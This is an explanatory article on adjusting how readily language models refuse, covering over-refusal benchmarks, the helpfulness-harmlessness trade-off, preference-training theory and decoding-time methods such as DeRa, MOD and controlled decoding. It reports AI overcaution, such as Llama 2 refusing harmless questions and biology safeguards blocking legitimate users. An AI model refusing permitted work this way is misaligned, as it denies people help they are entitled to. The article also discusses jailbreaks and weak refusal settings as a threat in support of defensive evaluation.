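# Adjusting how readily a language model refuses, by changing its decoding or its activations

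## Refusal, over-refusal and the places where a model can be adjusted

Developers train large language models to refuse, or decline, requests that could help someone cause harm. This training gives each model a refusal strength, which is how readily it declines requests, as measured by its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. Most users experience this strength as fixed, but it can be changed while the model runs. A dial is a number that an operator sets at that point to make the model refuse more or less, without retraining. Researchers have built dials by mixing the predictions of several models, by altering a model's internal state, and by training a model in advance to follow a stated setting.

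Over-refusal is when a model declines a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, meaning a computer program that has stopped responding, because the question resembles one about how to kill a person. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models on such pairs, using 250 safe prompts that borrow the vocabulary of dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from the safe ones as little as possible. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, running with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It would not explain even how to kill an opponent in the video game Call of Duty. A small model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe prompts, but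 it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

Stronger safety training tends to increase both correct refusals and over-refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training that makes a model refuse more truly toxic prompts can also make it reject prompts that only look toxic. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but the tendency remains. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests in a coding tool, but also over-refused more often. A month later Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless replies to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, so a reduction in one error need not bring an equal increase in the other.

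Even a model that never misread a request would serve some deployments badly, because the right answer can depend on who is asking. Many network defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of advanced security requests. The company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them. It completed 2.0% without the outer safety filters, which OpenAI lifts for approved defenders, so nearly all the refusing on this test happened in the model itself. To address this, OpenAI trained a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%, and restricted it to vetted users.

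Safeguards can also block too much, as happened with biology questions. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all of them blocked, because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. A separate classifier detected the questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that this frustrated legitimate users, and reports that an August update reduced the number of questions diverted by about 85%. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked.

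A fixed refusal policy applies the same boundary to students, clinicians and vulnerability researchers. A developer can train another model for each audience, as OpenAI did, but each one requires its own training run. An adjustable refusal setting could let a single model serve all of them.

### How a model picks a token, and where a setting can enter

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It turns the text so far into vectors and passes them through a stack of layers. The vector of numbers that it holds for a token at a given layer is an activation. From the last layer's activation at the end of the text, the model computes its logits, one score for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

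p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The program running the model then samples a token from these probabilities or, in greedy decoding, takes the most likely one. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose only two tokens are likely to start a reply, "Sorry" with a logit of 2 and "First" with a logit of 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Adding 2 to the logit of "First" swaps these probabilities. Adding 2 to both logits would change nothing, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. Since each later token depends on the earlier ones, adjusting the logits for the first token can determine whether the whole reply is a refusal.

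A setting can enter this process at the prompt, the activations, the logits or the weights.

The prompt is the easiest of these to change. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, full refusals of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%. Adding a system prompt that asked for caution raised the Mistral model's full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%. Wording affects how strongly a model refuses, but unevenly. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 gave fewer full refusals for every type of safe prompt, but more partial refusals for some types, including questions set in a safe context such as a game.

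Inside the model, an operator can add a vector v to the activation h at a chosen layer:

h ← h + α·v

Here α is the steering coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector is applied. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) compares several ways of finding such a vector. The natural choice is a refusal direction, along which refused and answered prompts differ. The operator can also change the logits, either by combining the scores of several models before the softmax, as Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) do in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, or by adding a reward score to each candidate.

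The weights are the numbers that training sets, so changing them means retraining. GPT-5.6-Cyber is therefore a new model, not an existing model with a different setting. Trained conditioning avoids retraining for each adjustment by changing the weights once, so that the model then responds to a setting in its prompt. Anthropic's biology classifier acts at none of the four places, because it determines which model receives the question without changing how that model computes each token.

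### Helpfulness against harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is the classic measurement of the conflict. The Anthropic team collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The team then trained preference models, networks that learn to give a higher score to the reply people judged better, on mixtures of the two sets. The mixtures ran from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each.

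A preference model trained on only one kind of data scored significantly below chance on the other kind. Chance is half of the comparisons, so the model was systematically choosing the wrong reply. A model that has learnt only that people like full answers, for example, will rank a full answer to a dangerous question above a polite refusal.

Training on mixed data largely fixed the problem, and larger models did better. When Bai and colleagues multiplied the weight of the harmlessness data in training by ten, their smallest model, with 13 million parameters, lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest, with 52 billion, lost only 1.5%. They suggest that the larger models were better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from models failing to tell these requests apart.

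Some of the evasiveness also came from the data. Early assistants in the project answered every remotely sensitive message with the same evasions, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. A reply like "I can't answer that" earns a good harmlessness score and is easy to learn. Because the crowdworkers marked the worse reply, the data contained little guidance on what a good response to a harmful request looks like. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

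Later evidence suggests the link is even weaker. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe replies to harmful ones (r = −0.032). A sample of 21 models could miss a moderate correlation, but a strong one would have shown. How often a model refuses is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe. There could still be a real trade-off within each model, because models differ so much in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones that a comparison across models can hide it.

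### What preference training aims at

To turn preference scores into behaviour, developers usually start from a reference model, the model as it stood before preference training, and reward it for replies that score well while penalising it for drifting away. Shi and colleagues write the standard goal as finding the policy π (the model seen as a rule for choosing replies) that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

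In this expression, x is the prompt, y is a reply that the policy writes, r is the reward, and E is the average over prompts and replies. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's replies. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model π_ref, and grows as the policy more often writes replies that the reference model would seldom write. The KL strength β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

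The problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = (1/Z(x)) · π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gives to a reply by a factor that grows with the reward. This factor grows quickly when β is small and stays close to one when β is large. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over every possible reply, makes the probabilities add up to one.

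Expanding the KL term in the objective gives −β times the average of log[π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))]. By definition, π_ref · exp(r/β) equals Z · π_opt, so the objective is −β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) plus the average of β · log Z. Only the first term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π_opt.

Suppose the reference model refuses a borderline prompt 20% of the time, and refusing earns one more unit of reward than answering. The optimal policy then refuses about 22% of the time when β = 10, 40% when β = 1, 65% when β = 0.5, and practically always when β = 0.1.

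*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The penalty matters on this view because without it, as *SuperHF* (2023) explains, the best policy puts all its probability on a single top-scoring reply.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and a given model may be some way from it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which training with an explicit KL penalty achieved no higher true reward than stopping training early. Bai and colleagues used a penalty so small (0.001) that they thought it might be unnecessary.

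The formula is useful for adjusting refusal because the reward can combine several objectives. Shi and colleagues give each objective a preference weight w, with the weights adding up to one. At 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the reward is 0.7 · r_help + 0.3 · r_harm. For any weights, the formula specifies the policy that training on that blend should produce, before anyone has trained it. But computing Z(x) requires summing over all possible replies, which is infeasible, so a method that applies the formula while the model runs has to avoid that sum, usually by working token by token.

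### Measuring a trade-off

Two rates describe a model's ordinary behaviour. Compliance on harmless prompts is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, or 100% minus its over-refusal rate. Harmful compliance is the share of plainly worded harmful prompts to which it gives an unsafe reply. A third rate, attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a particular attack. The attack is typically a jailbreak, a prompt built to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. A model can have very low harmful compliance and still have a high attack success rate under a jailbreak.

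All of these rates depend on who or what labels the replies. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Anthropic's models often responded to worrying requests by directing users to support services, and the automatic classifier counted those replies as engagement even though they gave no harmful help. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) therefore labels refusal and harm separately. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusal on five levels, from a direct answer to a shutdown that rejects even safe related questions. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge every reply. The judges agreed well on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance, so small differences in harmful compliance between papers with different judges deserve little weight.

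To compare trade-offs, researchers plot the two rates against each other. Here are four of the models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested on OR-Bench, a set of prompts designed to provoke over-refusal:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |

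Qwen does better than Llama on both rates, so someone who cares only about these two rates has no reason to choose Llama. From Falcon to Qwen to DeepSeek, refusals become less common and unsafe replies more common. These three models form the group's Pareto front, the set of models for which no alternative in the group improves one rate without worsening the other.

Hypervolume summarizes a front in one number. Both rates are first converted into scores where higher is better, which gives Qwen 99.20% on harmless prompts and 99.84% on harmful ones. The calculation also needs a reference point, such as 0% on both scores. Each model's scores and the reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. For the three models on the front it is 0.9957 out of a possible 1. Qwen alone covers 0.9904, and Llama adds nothing. The result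 depends heavily on the reference point. If it is moved to 90% on both scores, DeepSeek adds nothing either, because its score on harmful prompts is only 70.29%. Two hypervolumes are comparable only if they share a reference point and a scale.

### What a good dial needs

With a dial, each point on the plot is one setting of the same model, and the points form a curve. The first requirement is that the dial have a smooth and predictable effect. A small change in the setting should produce slightly more or less refusal, in the expected direction and on every kind of prompt. The system prompts in *XSTest* don't meet this requirement, since full and partial refusals sometimes moved in opposite directions.

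It is harder to adjust refusal selectively. An adjustment that raises refusals of the Python question as fast as refusals of its harmful counterpart only shifts the boundary. Anthropic's account of its biology classifier shows the difference between shifting the boundary and improving the trade-off. At launch, the classifier had a wide safety margin, meaning that it blocked a band of questions that were almost certainly benign. Narrowing that margin lets more harmless questions through, but with an unchanged classifier it would also let through more dangerous ones. Anthropic also retrained the classifier to draw finer distinctions, which improves the trade-off. Most adjustments to refusal shift the boundary, and a selective one would improve the trade-off somewhat.

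Goyal and Daumé use "efficacy" for how well a method changes its target behavior and "specificity" for how well it leaves everything else unchanged. Their running example is a model that refuses to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should stop this refusal while leaving the model's fluency, general knowledge and mathematics intact, which they check with standard benchmarks. The model should also still refuse truly harmful requests, which they check by counting replies that lack a refusal phrase and by having a second model score the harm.

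Their last test puts jailbreaks in front of the harmful requests and repeats the safety measurements. Few earlier studies of steering had done this. It can overturn a good result, because a steered model may still refuse plain harmful requests but be easier to trick than before. An adjustable refusal control has to pass this test at every setting an operator makes available, especially if users can choose the setting, because attackers will choose the weakest one.

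## Mixing the next-token predictions of several models

Preference training usually leaves a developer with both the reference model and the aligned model trained from it. Both produce logits for the same list of tokens, so a program can run them side by side and combine their logits before the softmax. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that one way of combining them, which they call DeRa, approximates retraining the aligned model at a different KL strength.

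### Imitating a different KL strength

Suppose a developer has trained a model at KL strength β and wants to know how it would behave at β/λ, where λ is a number chosen when the model runs. Setting λ to 2 halves the penalty for drifting from the reference model. By the exact solution given earlier, retraining at β/λ would aim for

π_β/λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [exp(r(x, y)/β)]^λ

where ∝ means "equal, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one". For the model already trained at β, the same solution rearranges to exp(r/β) = Z · π_β/π_ref, where Z is the normalising sum. Putting this into the formula gives

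π_β/λ ∝ π_ref · (π_β/π_ref)^λ = π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ

The factor Z^λ drops out because it is the same for every reply. The ratio of the two models' probabilities replaces the reward, so an operator needs no reward model.

The reference model refuses the earlier borderline prompt 20% of the time, and the model trained at β = 1 refuses it 40% of the time. The odds of refusal are 0.25 to 1 and 0.68 to 1, so training multiplied them by 2.72. With λ = 2, DeRa applies that factor twice, which raises the odds to 1.85 to 1, or a 65% refusal rate. The formula gives the same rate for training at β = 0.5. With λ = 0.5, DeRa applies the square root of the factor, and the refusal rate is 29%.

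Working with whole replies is infeasible, so Liu and colleagues apply the same rule to each next token. Taking logarithms turns the powers into multiplications:

p = softmax(λ · h_aligned + (1 − λ) · h_ref)

Here h stands for each model's logits. The formula gives the reference model at λ = 0, the aligned model at λ = 1, and a blend of the two for values in between. Above 1, it extrapolates beyond the aligned model.

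To test how well DeRa imitates retraining, Liu and colleagues trained separate models at several KL strengths and compared each with DeRa at the matching λ. In a toy task that rewarded summaries of a certain length, the two earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. For the more realistic task of summarising Reddit posts, they tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10 and had Google's PaLM 2 judge the results on 1,000 posts. The results for DeRa and the retrained models again agreed well, and both showed that the original KL strength had been too high. But when the team checked how often each model assigned a higher probability to the summary that people preferred, the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as λ increased.

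Extrapolation also magnifies errors. At λ = 10 the combined logits are 10 · h_aligned − 9 · h_ref, so an error of 0.1 in one of the aligned model's logits becomes an error of 1. In one example, a model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding any of its own. It did this well at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent.

The evidence on refusal comes from a single prompt, a request for the chat model Zephyr-7B to explain how to make a fake credit card. The model complied at λ = 0 and advised strongly against it at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still objected, but in garbled text. At λ = 1/6 it condemned criminal activity but still offered a general overview. A test that counts refusal phrases could record that reply as a refusal.

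DeRa can also help find a good KL strength for training with little compute. Zephyr scored almost as well on a chat benchmark at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 1, so Liu and colleagues retrained it at the KL strength corresponding to λ = 0.5. The retrained model's chat score was 7.23 out of 10, against 7.37 for the original. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 12.7% to 30.0%, which restored much of the mathematical ability lost in the original preference training.

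Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, tested DeRa on newer models at λ = 2. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding chat prompts, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 26.2% to 36.3%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 45.5% to 58.0%. Among smaller models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 11.6% to 19.8%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 15.6% to 9.9%. Both small models did worse on a second benchmark, though the paper lists identical DeRa scores for the two, which may be a copying error.

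In the same paper, Zhu and colleagues describe a version that uses only one model. They copy the model's bottom layer, insert the copy before the original layers and train only the copy. They then run the text through the model twice, with and without the added layer, and use λ to blend the two sets of logits. Changing λ moved one such model between long and short reasoning, and the amount of reasoning changed most sharply around λ = 0.5.

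As λ rose from 0.5 to 2, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model's score on the first turn of a conversation rose from 8.17 to 8.51, but its score on the second turn fell from 7.53 to 5.58. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, which contained only single-turn conversations. DeRa's λ scales everything that preference training changed, including changes the developer didn't want. If training taught a model to over-refuse, a higher λ will increase over-refusal along with correct refusals.

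### One model for each objective

In Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding (MOD), a developer trains a separate copy of one reference model for each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The operator then chooses a preference weight for each objective and uses these weights to mix the copies' predictions.

The rule follows from the same exact solution. If model i has reached the optimum for its own reward r_i, taking logarithms of that solution recovers the reward from the model:

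r_i/β = log(π_i/π_ref) + log Z_i

The policy that the operator wants is the optimum for the weighted reward:

π_w ∝ π_ref · exp(Σ_i w_i · r_i/β)

Substituting the first line into the second, and dropping each Z_i because it is the same for every reply, gives

π_w ∝ π_ref · Π_i (π_i/π_ref)^(w_i) = π_ref^(1 − Σw_i) · Π_i π_i^(w_i)

The weights add up to one, so the exponent on π_ref is zero and the reference model disappears:

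π_w ∝ Π_i π_i^(w_i)

With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, the operator raises the helpful model's probability to the power 0.7 and multiplies it by the harmless model's probability raised to the power 0.3. This amounts to averaging their logits with the same weights. If the weights sum to less than one, the reference model gets the remaining weight. DeRa is the case with a single objective of weight λ.

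When one model gives a reply a very low probability, a weighted product suppresses that reply much more than an average does. Suppose the helpful model gives a dangerous reply a probability of 50% and the harmless model gives it one in a million. With equal weights, the average is 25% and the product is 0.07% before rescaling, so the harmless model can nearly rule out the reply on its own. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the product "consensus-seeking" for this reason, and prove that it is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences to the component models.

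The weights show the relative influence of each objective only if the developer trained every component at the same KL strength β and with rewards on comparable scales. If the helpful model used β = 0.05 and the harmless model β = 0.1, equal weights would favour helpfulness two to one, because the product scales each reward by w_i/β_i. Doubling the scale of one reward has the same effect. An operator therefore can't assume that a weight of 0.5 is neutral, and has to find the useful range by testing.

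On average, changing the mixing weights moves behaviour in the intended direction. Shi and colleagues mixed three Llama 2 models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They kept the helpfulness weight at 0.2 and raised the harmlessness weight from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6, lowering the humour weight by the same amount. The average harmlessness score rose from 0.48 to 0.85 to 1.16, while helpfulness fell from 0.01 to −0.19 to −0.40 although its weight was unchanged. The scores came from the same reward models that had guided the training, so they show that the weights control those rewards, but not that people would find the replies safer. Weights below 0 or above 1 can push a model towards harm, so an operator should restrict the weights that users can set.

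### What the Legendre transform adds

The formula for π_w still needs a normaliser, the sum of the products over every possible reply. Shi and colleagues avoid it by changing the problem. Instead of sampling from the ideal distribution, they look for one good reply, the one that the reference model finds most probable among all those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold:

maximise π_ref(y|x) subject to Σ_i w_i · r_i(x, y) ≥ c

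They use the Legendre transform, a tool from convex optimisation that describes a function by its slopes, to prove that the reply with the highest mixed score solves this problem for some value of c. The score is π_ref multiplied by a quantity that increases with the weighted reward, so any reply with a higher π_ref and at least as much reward would have scored higher than the top reply, which is impossible. Finding the top reply requires no normaliser, since dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

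The theorem adds little for the KL penalty, because that penalty's normaliser only divides the scores. It matters more for other penalties in the same family, the f-divergences, because many of them put the normaliser inside a nonlinear function, where it does not cancel. The theorem lets MOD drop the normaliser in those cases too. With forward KL, for example, which averages over the reference model's replies rather than the policy's, a weighted harmonic mean replaces the weighted product.

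The threshold c is whatever reward the winning reply earns, so an operator cannot use the theorem to require a minimum level of harmlessness.

The theorem also requires a barrier penalty, whose slope becomes infinite as the probability of a reply approaches zero. KL has this property, so a model trained to the optimum never gives any reply zero probability. Without a barrier, the helpful model might always write a full answer and the harmless model might always refuse. The best compromise could be a partial answer with a warning, or a referral to an expert, but the two models' predictions would not indicate which. Shi and colleagues prove that without a barrier, any method that only combines the trained models can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy.

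### A smooth dial that acts as a switch

Consider one prompt for which only three tokens could start the reply. The helpful model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.10, "Sure" 0.70 and "It" 0.20. The harmless model gives them 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. At a harmlessness weight of 0.25, the product for "Sorry" is 0.10^0.75 × 0.80^0.25 = 0.168. The products for "Sure" and "It" are 0.362 and 0.186. Dividing each by their total of 0.716 gives the second row of this table:

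| Harmlessness weight | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "It" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | "Sure" |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.26 | "Sure" |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.27 | "Sorry" |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.22 | "Sorry" |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | "Sorry" |

The probabilities change gradually, but greedy decoding, which Shi and colleagues used, only looks at which is largest. The helpful model favours "Sure" over "Sorry" by 7 to 1, and the harmless model favours "Sorry" over "Sure" by 16 to 1. The two tokens tie when 7^(1−w) = 16^w, which gives

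w = ln 7 / (ln 7 + ln 16) ≈ 0.412

Raising the weight from 0.41 to 0.42 increases the underlying probability of "Sorry" by less than one percentage point, but it changes the first word of every reply to this prompt from "Sure" to "Sorry".

The weight at which the answer switches to a refusal varies between prompts. If the request is clearly harmful, the helpful model may already give refusal a fairly high probability, so a small harmlessness weight is enough. If the request is clearly harmless, both models may rank "Sure" first, and no weight between 0 and 1 changes the answer. The refusal rate over thousands of prompts can therefore rise smoothly with the weight, even though the answer to each prompt switches abruptly. This makes the average curve a poor guide to what an individual user will see, and slightly rewording a request could change whether it is refused.

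Sampling removes the jump but makes the model inconsistent. Near the tie, "Sorry" has a probability of about 36%, so a user who asked the same question several times would get "Sorry" on some attempts and "Sure" on others.

### Why normalising at each token is an approximation

DeRa and MOD both derive their formulas for whole replies and then apply them one token at a time. The products in the formulas can be split by token, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, but the normaliser cannot. The exact formula divides by the same total for every reply, whereas sampling token by token divides at each step by a total that depends on the text so far.

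In the example above, the three products at equal weights add up to 0.64. They would add up to 1 if the two models agreed completely, and the gap between the sum and 1 measures how much they disagree. Rescaling at each token removes this difference, so a reply that includes a passage where the models disagree ends up with too much probability.

Suppose that the two models agree on everything that follows "Sorry" or "It". After "Sure", the helpful model gives instructions 90% of the time and a warning 10% of the time, while the harmless model does the reverse. The products after "Sure" then add up to 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, so replies beginning with "Sure" should lose 40% of their share before the final rescaling. Normalising over whole replies gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.50 and "Sure" 0.20, while the shortcut of normalising at each token gives them 0.44 and 0.29. The shortcut therefore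 makes the model refuse too rarely. If the models disagreed after "Sorry" instead, it would make the model refuse too often.

Chan and colleagues measured a similar distortion in a toy case with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They mixed its predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who were both. Mixing token by token put too much probability on vague endings such as "a great guy", whose early words suit either prompt, and too little on "Carl Sagan". They then compared token-by-token mixing and mixing over whole replies with the model's predictions for a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. Across 200 completions, the correlation with those predictions was 0.958 for whole-reply mixing and 0.090, indistinguishable from zero, for token-by-token mixing.

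Greedy decoding needs no normaliser, but it has a related weakness because it chooses a first token without considering what comes after it. MOD's algorithm can track several candidate replies at once, which helps somewhat, but Shi and colleagues tracked only one in their experiments. They acknowledge that decoding at the token level may lower quality.

Chan and colleagues correct the error with sequential Monte Carlo. Their program writes several partial replies in parallel and weights each by how strongly the mixture supports it. When the weights become too uneven, it drops low-weight replies and duplicates high-weight ones. With enough parallel replies, the method converges on the exact mixture. For weighted products, closer approximations were mostly associated with more accurate answers on tasks such as word sorting. The team tested only tasks with a single checkable criterion, so it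 is unknown whether the correction would make adjustments to refusal more predictable.

### When the component models are imperfect

MOD's derivation assumes that each component is the exact optimum for its reward, which real training never reaches. Shi and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss. As shown earlier, a policy's objective falls short of the best possible by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. Their theorem bounds that divergence for the mixture:

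KL(actual mixture ‖ ideal mixture) ≤ 2 · exp(C) · L

L is the largest gap between the log-probabilities that a trained component and its ideal version assign to the same reply. C is an upper bound on how far the components and their ideal versions diverge from the reference model, measured as KL(π_ref ‖ π_i).

The factor exp(C) appears because the proof divides by the sum of the ideal mixture's products, which can be as small as exp(−C). Successful safety training makes C large. If the reference model answers a harmful prompt 80% of the time and the harmless model 0.1%, C is at least 5.0, so exp(C) is at least about 150. Shi and colleagues suggest that C is a small constant in practice, but that is doubtful for the prompts on which refusal matters most.

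However, the factor can be avoided. If every component's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal, so is their weighted average, and the logarithm of its normalising total is within L of zero. The mixture's log-probabilities are therefore within 2L of the ideal, and the divergence is at most 2L for any C.

L is the more demanding assumption. It is a worst case over every possible reply, including replies so rare that training hardly affected them. It also grows with length, because log-probabilities add up along a reply. A consistent error of 0.01 per token amounts to 3 over 300 tokens and permits a divergence of 6. A typical reply could then be about 400 times as likely under the actual mixture as under the ideal one. Measuring L for a real model would require the ideal model for comparison. The theorem also covers only mixtures normalised over whole replies, so working token by token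 adds further error.

Imperfect models can still mix well. Shi and colleagues trained three models for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and deliberately stopped training them early. With the KL penalty, an equal mixture averaged 59.5 across five quality scores, slightly above the best single model's 59.0. With another penalty from the same family, the mixture scored 56.0, below the best single model's 57.2.

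### Memory, time and vocabulary

Mixing reduces training but increases the compute and memory needed for decoding. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) places MOD among the methods that train once per objective rather than once per preference. Two trained models can therefore cover every balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. But every component must be kept in memory and run for each token. DeRa roughly doubles both decoding time and memory, and MOD needs more compute and memory as the number of objectives grows.

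Developers can reduce memory use by training low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that share one underlying model. Zhu and colleagues' added layer saves memory in a similar way, though it doubles the store of intermediate results that the model keeps for each conversation. Another option is to tune a small model instead. *Drift* (2025) describes a method that subtracts the small model's untuned logits from its tuned logits and adds the difference to a large model's logits. The large model runs only once per token, but this assumes that what the small model learnt carries over. *MATO* (2026) uses a single model and multiplies together its predictions under several prompts, each describing a different preference. Reward-guided decoding replaces the extra language models with a model that scores candidate text.

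Averaging the models' weights would take even less computation, since the result is one ordinary model. Liu and colleagues tried this and got worse results than from mixing logits. Shi and colleagues show why it can fail. In a model's attention layers, reversing the signs of two particular matrices leaves their product, and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. But averaging the reversed matrices with another model's can cancel out what they encode. When the team reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model, weight averaging gave noticeably worse results.

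Mixing logits also requires the models to share a vocabulary, because the logits being added must refer to the same token. The models can differ in size. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one of them trained for safety. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model and 0.1 on the safety model, the mixture had a toxicity rate of 0.58%, compared with 5% for the coding model alone. The mixture also scored higher on coding.

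Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens, so their next-token predictions can't be mixed directly. Chan and colleagues solve this by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. Any two models can then be mixed, but each reply takes many more steps, and each step must account for the different ways of dividing the same text into tokens.

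## Guiding a frozen model with reward models

Mixing predictions requires training a language model for each objective, which takes a lot of compute when the models are large. Reward-guided decoding leaves the large model frozen and trains a separate, often smaller, model to score its text. During generation, a program adds these scores to the large model's logits. Changing the weights on the scores shifts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

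The method is based on the exact solution given earlier, which multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(r/β), so 1/β sets the strength of the guidance.

### Why a score for finished answers cannot rank the next token

A standard reward model, like the preference models described earlier, gives one score to a complete reply. But a program choosing the next token has to compare candidates such as "Sorry", "Sure" and "It" before the reply is complete.

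ARGS, a method from 2024, applies the reward model directly to unfinished replies. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the resulting scores can be arbitrary, because the training loss contains only finished replies. Their example is a reward model that outputs zero for every unfinished reply and the correct reward for every finished one. It fits the training data perfectly, but guiding a model with it changes nothing until the last token, when the model has already refused or complied.

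Real reward models carry some information about partial replies, but not enough to guide a model well. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) compared ARGS with ordinary preference training, using GPT-4 as the judge. ARGS won 24% of the comparisons and lost 71%. In another test, it often produced gibberish as its replies grew longer.

A program could instead finish the reply from each candidate token and score the results. Transfer-Q does this for ten candidates at each step. Even with each continuation cut off after 20 tokens, it took 130.53 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 7.74 seconds for ARGS.

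Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on fragments of replies, with each fragment inheriting the label of its full reply. If a reply beginning "Sorry, I" was preferred to one beginning "Sure, here", the first fragment counts as better than the second. With enough data, the scores reflect how often replies with a given beginning are preferred. They prove that the resulting rule is a ratio of two policies, one for texts of the current length and one for texts a token shorter, and does not match any single optimal policy.

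### Controlled decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a prefix scorer, a model that predicts the final reward of a partial answer. Its target is the value of the text so far:

V(x, y₁…y_t) = average of r(x, y) over the ways the frozen model might finish the reply

Suppose that after "Sure", the frozen model writes a safe warning 30% of the time, which gets a harmlessness reward of 1, and dangerous instructions 70% of the time, which get a reward of −1. The harmlessness value of "Sure" is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

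There are two ways to train the scorer. The simpler one, adapted from an earlier method called FUDGE, samples replies from the frozen model, scores each finished reply, and trains the scorer to predict that score from every prefix of the reply. A single reply's score is a noisy estimate of a prefix's value, but the prediction that minimizes average squared error is the mean score of the replies that continue the prefix, which is its value.

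The second method, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of a prefix equals the average value after one more token, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities. Only the end of the reply receives a real reward, and training carries that information back towards the beginning. CD-Q can learn from replies that other models wrote.

In the token-by-token version, the program chooses the next token z from

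p(z) ∝ π_frozen(z) · exp(V(z)/β)

where V(z) is the value of the text after adding z. The normaliser is now a sum over the vocabulary, which is easy to compute. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is the unique best trade-off between the value of the next token and the KL penalty for that token.

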